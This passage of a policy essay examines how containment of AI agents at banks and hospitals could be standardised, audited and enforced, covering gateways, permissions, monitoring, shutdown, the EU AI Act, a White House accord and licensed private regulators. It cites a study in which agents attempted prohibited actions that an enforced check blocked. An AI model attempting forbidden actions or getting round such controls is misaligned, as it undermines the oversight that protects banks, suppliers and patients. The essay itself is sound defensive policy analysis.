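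Governments have more technical expertise than people often assume. The UK institute runs its own tests of advanced models and has had to repair its own containment, which is useful experience for writing advice. But that experience comes from laboratories, and the institute probably knows less about payment systems than a mid-sized bank does. Standards written by governments are also exposed to politics. In July 2025 the US administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. Those topics have little to do with containment, but a bank that builds its controls around a government text has to expect that the next administration may revise that text.

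Sector regulators know the business and have the legal authority to make a standard binding. They know less about the technology, and so far banking regulators have been reluctant to commit themselves. A binding federal rule normally requires a published proposal and a comment period, and the process often takes more than a year. Regulators can also grow close to the firms they supervise. The OCC gets most of its budget from fees paid by national banks, and some of those banks could move to a state charter if they found the OCC too strict.

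The payment example shows why banks should not set the level of protection alone. A group of identical banks would vote against requiring containment, because each would lose money on it even if all the others complied. The group would consider more of the losses than a single bank would, including those that one member's failure causes at another, but it would still ignore the losses of suppliers and customers, who have no vote.

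Formal standards bodies are supposed to let everyone take part, but companies can spare the time and travel money more easily than patients' groups or small suppliers can. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of the European AI committee in 2025 and linked just over half of them to companies or consultancies. That doesn't prove that companies control the result, and a committee without them would lack technical knowledge. Access to the finished standards is also a problem, because the bodies usually sell them. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and ordered the release of four of them.

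North American electricity standards involve several of these groups. Power companies and other interested parties draft and vote on the grid's cybersecurity standards through an industry body, NERC. A federal regulator then approves each standard or sends it back. Approved standards are mandatory, and violators can be fined. The regulator can order NERC to address a problem but can't write the standard itself. This lets people who know the equipment draft the standards, while a regulator with a public duty can reject weak ones.

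The first version of those standards, however, let each company decide which of its assets were critical and therefore covered. In 2009, NERC reported that only 31% of the separate companies answering its survey had identified any critical assets. Later versions replaced the companies' own judgement with fixed criteria. A containment standard that let each bank decide which of its agents were "high-impact" would risk the same result, with most banks identifying none.

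For banks, FINOS or a similar group could draft the requirements, NIST could supply the test procedures, and the banking regulators could decide how much protection is enough. This seems better than leaving the job to any one of them. It would take perhaps two years longer than another guidance document, and it would work only if the regulators were willing to reject a draft.

### Controls or outcomes

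Whoever writes the standard has to choose whether to require controls or outcomes. They might require every agent to have its own credential, or they might require that no more than one payment in 100,000 goes to the wrong account and let the bank decide how to achieve that.

Standards that specify outcomes address what suppliers care about, stay relevant when the technology changes, and allow cheaper methods that the standard-setters hadn't considered. If a standard requires specific controls instead, a firm can comply with controls that don't work, and it may then stop checking whether they do.

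The difficulty is proving a low failure rate before the agent starts work. If an agent passes n independent tests without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below one in 100,000, the bank would need about 300,000 test payments without an error. Showing that the yearly probability of a serious failure is below 2% would take about 150 years without one at a single bank, or one year without one at 150 similar banks.

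Good outcomes can also hide a missing control. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) compared written instructions with an enforced check on agents' actions, and found no violations in 384 simulated episodes with either. The agents never attempted a prohibited action under the instructions, but they did in 51 episodes under the check, which blocked every attempt. A standard based only on violations would pass both, although the instructions work only while the model obeys them and could fail when the vendor replaces it. If the episodes are independent, no violations in 384 episodes is also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.8%, or nearly 80 failures at a bank that runs 10,000 tasks a day.

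It is often better to test how a control performs, as in the earlier test with 1,000 payments. The vendor can then choose how to build the permission check, and faults can be found before a supplier loses money. Standards can set similar figures for the time between a stop command and the agent's last action, or for the share of planted errors that a monitor catches. Where nobody can design a convincing test, as with an approver's attention late in a shift, the standard may have to prescribe the control itself, even though that control will be rough.

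The card industry's data security standard offers one way to keep a containment standard flexible. Since 2022 it has stated an objective for most of its requirements. A company can implement the control as written or meet the objective in its own way. If it uses its own method, it has to document it, and an assessor has to devise a test for it. Large banks could use this second option for unusual systems. A small bank would probably follow the written control, which is cheaper to check and doesn't require its staff to design one.

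### One standard for a bank and a hospital

A single standard would save money because a vendor could build each control once and sell it to both industries. It would also address Clinton's complaint about separate regimes. Whether it could work depends on how much of the text could be the same for both industries. The table compares the text for the bank's payment agent with the text for the two hospital agents described earlier, which send discharge letters and forward dangerous laboratory results.

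| Part | Shared requirement | What the bank adds | What the hospital adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | All connections pass through a gate with a permitted list | Payment system and supplier database | Records system, laboratory and family doctors |
| Identity and permissions | Each agent has its own credential and only the rights its task needs | No right to change suppliers' bank details | No right to open restricted files, with an override for staff |
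| Approval | The system holds listed actions until a person decides | Large sums and new payees | Letters about protected patients, but never urgent results |
| Monitoring | Alerts reach a named person within a set time | Comparison with normal payments | Allowance for emergencies, and limits on who sees patient data |
| Logs | The agent cannot alter them, and they show who did what and when | Amount, account and invoice | As little patient detail as the investigation needs |
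| Shutdown | Staff can stop the agent and see what work is unfinished | An immediate full stop | A stop in stages, with a tested fallback |

The shared column is enough to write a useful standard, and the same product could support most of the sector's additions as settings. Shutdown is the exception. A rule that every agent must halt completely within ten seconds would protect the bank's money but could leave a patient's dangerous potassium result unread. A rule requiring a gradual stop would let the payment agent keep releasing money during an investigation.

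The text would therefore need a common core with a separate part for each sector. Engineers have already done this with IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. The car industry adapted its general requirements into ISO 26262. Each of NIST's overlays similarly adjusts a common catalogue to a particular use, and a banking or hospital regulator could add an overlay of its own.

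The core of the standard could come first, and the banking part could follow fairly soon, because banks already set payment limits and name approvers. The hospital part would take longer. Before anyone can write a shutdown requirement for a hospital, clinicians have to work out, task by task, how long a ward can safely do without the agent.

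## Who checks and enforces

Even a finished standard would stay voluntary until a law, a contract or a regulator obliged somebody to follow it. For a bank with an AI payment agent, such an obligation has four parts. The bank must owe someone a duty to contain the agent and must produce evidence that it has done so. Somebody outside the bank must check that evidence, and the bank must lose something if it fails the check.

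Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, trace a similar chain from law to certification and say who is responsible for each layer. Governments write the laws, standards bodies write the standards and assessment procedures, researchers and industry build the testing tools, and developers and auditors handle certification. When Agarwal and Nene applied the framework to fairness and incident reporting, they found that standardised assessment procedures, among other things, were missing. Containment also lacks these procedures and has several other gaps.

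| Link | Who acts today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Banking supervisors, through general rules on safe operation and outsourcing; the bank and vendor, through their contract | A binding rule that says what containment an agent needs |
| Evidence | The bank and the vendor, each from its own settings and logs | An agreed list of what to record and an agreed test |
| Outside check | Bank examiners, and auditors hired by the bank or vendor | A shared definition of independence, and access to the host and developer |
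| Penalty | Supervisors, often after harm; customers, by leaving | A predictable consequence for failing a check before anything goes wrong |

The less often examiners notice missing controls, the larger the penalty must be. In the running example, containment costs the bank $120,000 a year more than it saves, so the bank will skip it unless the expected annual penalty is higher than that. The penalty must exceed $1.2 million if examiners would notice the missing controls in one year out of ten, but only $240,000 if they would notice every other year.

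### What an auditor can test

An auditor can inspect a containment layer on a single day to check whether the controls exist, or over several months to check whether they keep working. The longer audit costs more, but approval and monitoring depend on people's habits, and an auditor can learn little about those in one day.

| Part | What an auditor can test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Whether the gate blocks connections to destinations off the permitted list | Routes that nobody thought to try |
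| Identity and permissions | Whether the payment system refuses forbidden actions from the agent's credential | Agents that staff set up without telling anyone |
| Approval | Whether large payments wait for a person, and who approved past ones | Whether that person read the invoice |
| Monitoring | How many planted errors raise an alert, and how fast someone responds | Errors unlike the planted ones |
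| Logs | Whether they match the bank's ledger and resist changes by the agent | Events that no system recorded |
| Shutdown | How long a stop takes in the middle of a batch, and what it leaves unfinished | Whether anyone would give the order in time |

Sampling also limits what an audit can show. A bank that holds 200 payments a day for approval holds about 50,000 in a working year. If an auditor draws 60 at random and finds a proper approval for each, the share of payments without one could still be as high as 5%, or 2,500 payments. A larger sample would narrow that range, but it would still show only that someone clicked "approve".

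An auditor working for the bank also needs permission to test the host's gate or the developer's monitoring, which the bank can grant only if it negotiated for that right. Some vendors cite the developer's reputation instead of offering such tests. Fathom's *The Missing Layer* draws on interviews by a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI. In it, the investor Dave Garland compares this reliance on reputation to calling a car safe because its engine is reliable while ignoring its faulty steering wheel. The bank can learn little about the vendor's own permission check from an audit of the model.

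Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at the Mount Sinai hospital group, told Fathom that traditional assurance works for products that always give the same output for the same input. An agent may handle an invoice correctly during an audit and differently the next day. Nadkarni therefore thinks agents need continuous controls as well as checks before deployment.

### Why approval ages

Suppose an auditor approves the payment agent in January and the vendor replaces the model in March. If the certificate lasts a year, the bank will spend ten months relying on tests of a model it no longer uses.

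Some of January's results still hold. A payment system that rejects unverified accounts does so whichever model sends the request, so the bank can keep relying on that test as long as nobody has changed the payment system. Results for monitoring become outdated much sooner. The new model may take different steps to make the same payment, and a monitor tuned to the old pattern could then raise constant false alarms or miss a real fault. The new model may also propose more payments that need approval, which gives reviewers less time for each. New tools can matter as much as a new model, since an agent that gains access to email could cause harm in a way the auditor never examined.

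Repeating the whole audit after every change would be safe but impractical. If an audit takes six weeks and the vendor changes the model three times a year, the bank spends 18 weeks a year waiting. It could stay on the old model during those weeks, but only until the developer withdraws it. It would be better for the auditor to approve a fixed set of automatic tests and a list of changes that require the bank to rerun them. The bank could run the tests overnight, and until the new model passed, it could draft payments but not release them. The auditor would return once a year, or sooner after a major change, to check the tests themselves.

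### Sector regulators

Banking supervisors could do much of this checking with powers they already have. They can inspect a bank, demand its records, order it to fix its controls and fine it. In August 2020, after a large data breach at Capital One, the OCC fined the bank $80 million for failing to set up effective risk assessment before moving systems to the cloud. The OCC did not need a law about cloud computing to do this. US banking agencies can also examine certain companies that provide services to banks, which may include the vendor or the host.

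But the fine came a year after the bank disclosed the breach, and examining an agent before it fails is harder than penalising a bank afterwards. Without a pass mark, examiners must use personal judgement, and two banks with identical controls could get different results. Supervisors could solve this by adopting a standard, so the objection is mainly to how they use their powers now. It is harder to fix their limited view of what happens outside their own industry. If a model fault first appears in a hospital, a bank examiner may not hear of it until a bank has the same problem.

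### A dedicated authority and the EU AI Act

A dedicated AI regulator could collect reports from every sector and would need only one team of specialists. The usual objection is that this team would know a lot about models but little about payments or hospital wards.

The EU has come closest to creating one, and its rules for banks largely reflect that objection. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most systems that use them. The national financial supervisor oversees high-risk systems at banks unless the country chooses another authority, according to the text of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It can add the checks to its existing inspections. A bank with a loan-screening agent therefore deals with a supervisor it already knows, but a view across sectors depends on national authorities sharing what they find.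 They can do this through the European AI Board, whose September agenda included recent AI incidents and enforcement priorities, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026).

The Act is weaker on outside checks. For most of its listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring and critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*. The provider verifies its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. The vendor of the loan-screening agent would therefore assess its own product, and the supervisor would see that assessment only if it asked. AI in medical devices follows the procedure in device law, which involves an outside body for many devices.

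None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that the first harmonised standard came out in October 2026 and covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems. A vendor can now use it to demonstrate its quality management, but still has no harmonised standard for testing whether people can stop the agent.

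EU banks welcomed the postponement (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*), although a duty to tell customers about chatbots still took effect in August. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. The delay is easier to defend for containment than for the Act as a whole, because enforcing a duty with no agreed test would have left each vendor to invent its own. But the EU required no interim evidence, although it could have asked for something like a yearly shutdown drill.

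The Act's fines are large enough to deter, at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of most provider and deployer duties. The bank saves $120,000 a year by skipping containment, and even a $15 million fine would outweigh that saving if the yearly chance of paying it exceeded 0.8%. But the payment agent is probably not high-risk, so its bank faces no such fine on any date.

### The White House Accord

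The US government has relied on promises instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour and makes sure they do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an external auditor checks them again. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

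The Accord had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed on a schedule with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance.

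The companies' deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before their deadline for settling the standards the auditors will apply. Each company can also write its own minimum, so two auditors could approve quite different levels of protection. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The Accord is not legally binding, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Mascellino reports that Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission might still bring a deception claim against a company that falsely told customers it had hired an auditor. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force.

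It also doesn't cover banks, hospitals or utilities. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest cloud services, haven't signed either. An auditor could confirm that a developer monitors its own tests properly without learning whether a bank's agent can change a supplier's account number. The audit could still tell a bank about the developer's monitoring. But the auditors report to the developer's board, and none of the dated commitments gives customers a copy of the report, so a bank would have to ask for one in its contract.

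### Regulatory markets

Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) that governments and industry would each do this job badly alone. They say governments have a technical deficit, meaning that legislatures and agencies cannot turn broad goals into technical requirements quickly enough. Leaving the task to industry creates a democratic deficit, because private engineers then make choices that belong to the public. In the 1830s, engineers could write standards for steamboat boilers without much public debate because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. But people disagree about what counts as fair treatment by an AI system, and engineers have no special authority to decide it.

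Containment has a democratic deficit too, because somebody has to make decisions that are not purely technical, such as how much loss a bank may leave with its suppliers or how long a hospital may interrupt a service to stop a suspicious agent. The technical deficit may be less severe. Hadfield and Clark themselves describe a Chinese standard that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. This suggests that a government can set a pass mark, though they note that nobody yet knows how the standard will affect the quality and cost of the models.

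Their solution, which they first proposed in 2019, is a market of licensed private regulators. Applied to payment agents, it would work as follows:

1. The government sets the outcome. It might say that no more than one payment in 100,000 may go to the wrong account, or state a principle, such as keeping payments traceable.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence and show that their methods achieve the outcome.
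3. The law obliges every bank with a payment agent to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. Each bank chooses one and can switch later. The regulators compete on cost and convenience, while the licence is supposed to hold quality constant.
5. The chosen regulator sets technical requirements, monitors the bank and penalises violations. It might build software that continually samples the bank's transactions and checks how its agents perform.
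6. The government audits the results, for instance by examining random transactions from each regulator's clients. It can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients do badly.

This would give private companies a reason to invest in better tests, much as developers have a reason to invest in better models. The government would oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 firms. A regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so a vendor could satisfy all those countries through one set of checks, even if they disagreed about the outcomes.

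The scheme could start before anyone has written a complete standard. In Hadfield and Clark's example of testing models for dangerous biological knowledge, a panel of experts judges the first applicants against a general principle and adds specific measures as experience grows. A panel could license the first containment auditors in the same way.

Hadfield and Clark concede that government would still need its own technical experts, money for oversight and the will to use its powers. Clark's employer would be among the regulated companies, which is a reason to examine closely how strict the licensing would be in practice.

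### Fathom's case for independent verification

Fathom makes a similar proposal from the deployer's side. It argues that a few developers build the models, but customers and regulators hold the company that uses them accountable when something goes wrong. The better deployers have built careful controls, each largely from scratch, but cannot prove this in a way that an insurer or regulator would recognise. Auditors cannot grow because demand for their work is irregular.

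Fathom wants shared standards that deployers help to define, and independent organisations that test AI systems against outcomes the government sets. It reports that bills to establish such organisations have advanced in Virginia and Connecticut. Nadkarni would have a hospital use external auditors only for high-risk decisions, because hiring them for every use would be unworkable. By that reasoning, the hospital should get an outside audit for the agent that forwards dangerous laboratory results, but not for a simple agent that schedules meetings.

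*The Missing Layer* also includes the best argument against moving quickly, which comes from its interviews. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation non-profit Humane Intelligence, says there is no standard way to vet an AI evaluator, no shared definition of independence and no legal protection for those who try to be independent. If a state licensed verifiers now, it would be certifying people to apply tests that mostly do not exist. A first licence, like a first standard, could be limited to the simpler controls that auditors already know how to test, as long as the certificate made clear what it left out.

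### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Better tests would not remove the conflict of interest in licensed verification, because the bank chooses and pays its verifier. In the example, a bank gains $120,000 a year if a lenient verifier passes it without proper containment, so an honest verifier would have to charge $120,000 less to win the business. Garland complains to Fathom about badges from firms that charge a fee to approve a limited demonstration.

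Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat, and cite two cautionary examples from other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. Boeing did much of the certification work on its own 737 MAX under an aviation regulator with too little money to supervise it properly. Hadfield and Clark propose to deter private regulators from helping clients cheat by threatening them with the loss of their licences.

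That threat works well for common errors but badly for rare disasters. If a verifier has 30 client banks that each make 10,000 payments a day, the government can tell within days whether more than one payment in 100,000 goes astray. But suppose a strict verifier and a lenient one have 30 clients each, and the yearly chance of a serious failure is 2% for each of the strict verifier's clients and 5% for each of the lenient one's. In a given year, the lenient verifier has about a 20% chance of a clean record, while the strict one has a 45% chance of at least one failure. A government that revoked licences on a single year's results would often punish the wrong firm.

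Changing who hires and pays the auditor looks more promising. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

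A banking supervisor could copy this by assigning auditors from a licensed pool, charging banks a standard fee and sending its own testers to repeat a few of the checks. Containment is harder to measure than pollution, so the repeat checks would probably catch fewer bad audits. Assigning auditors would also remove some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to improve the tools. As a compromise, banks could choose their own monitoring software and the supervisor could choose who inspects it.

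### Large buyers and the email precedent

A large buyer can enforce containment without a new law by refusing to buy agents that lack it. Email shows how quickly this pressure can work. For years almost anyone could forge the sender's address on an email. By 2012 engineers had developed three methods that together let a receiving system check whether a message really came from the domain in the sender's address, but many senders did not use them.

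In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring all three from bulk senders, which for Google meant companies sending about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. Senders that did not comply risked having their messages delayed, rejected or treated as spam. Google reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65% that year, and Microsoft introduced a similar rule for its consumer email in 2025. CircleID's *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing* argues that governments could do the same for AI by buying only from companies that follow a minimum protocol. Its author, Justin Flores, wrote one such protocol and discloses his interest in its adoption. His protocol is mainly meant to protect people from harmful outputs, but the argument about buying power also applies to containment.

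The US government already sets conditions on the AI it buys. A July 2025 order told federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Agencies could also use their contracts to require separate credentials for each agent and a tested stop function. Large banks could ask for the same, and small hospitals could do so through the purchasing groups that already negotiate many of their supply contracts.

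Standards were easier to enforce for email than they are for AI agents. Gmail can check every incoming message automatically, in a fraction of a second and at almost no cost, whereas a buyer of agents needs an audit that soon goes out of date. A company that wants to reach Gmail users must meet Google's requirements, but a vendor that dislikes one bank's terms can sell to another. Even so, many senders did the minimum the rules allowed, publishing a policy requesting no action against forged messages, which blocks very little. Authentication also verifies only where a message came from, so a fraudster with a properly registered domain can pass.

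Large buyers also have to verify what suppliers tell them. From the end of 2017, the US defence department required contractors that handled sensitive information to apply a set of NIST security controls, but it mostly relied on the contractors' own word that they had done so. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors were not applying the controls consistently. Since November 2025 the department has been phasing in a certification scheme, which requires outside assessment for some of the more sensitive work.

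A bank's purchasing terms will also tend to protect the bank. It has good reason to demand a permission check that stops it from paying the same invoice twice, but less reason to pay extra for controls that mainly help suppliers get paid on time. A government buyer can insist on those controls for the public's sake. The government buys few of the payment agents that commercial banks use, but a vendor that has built a control for a federal agency can offer it to banks at little extra cost.
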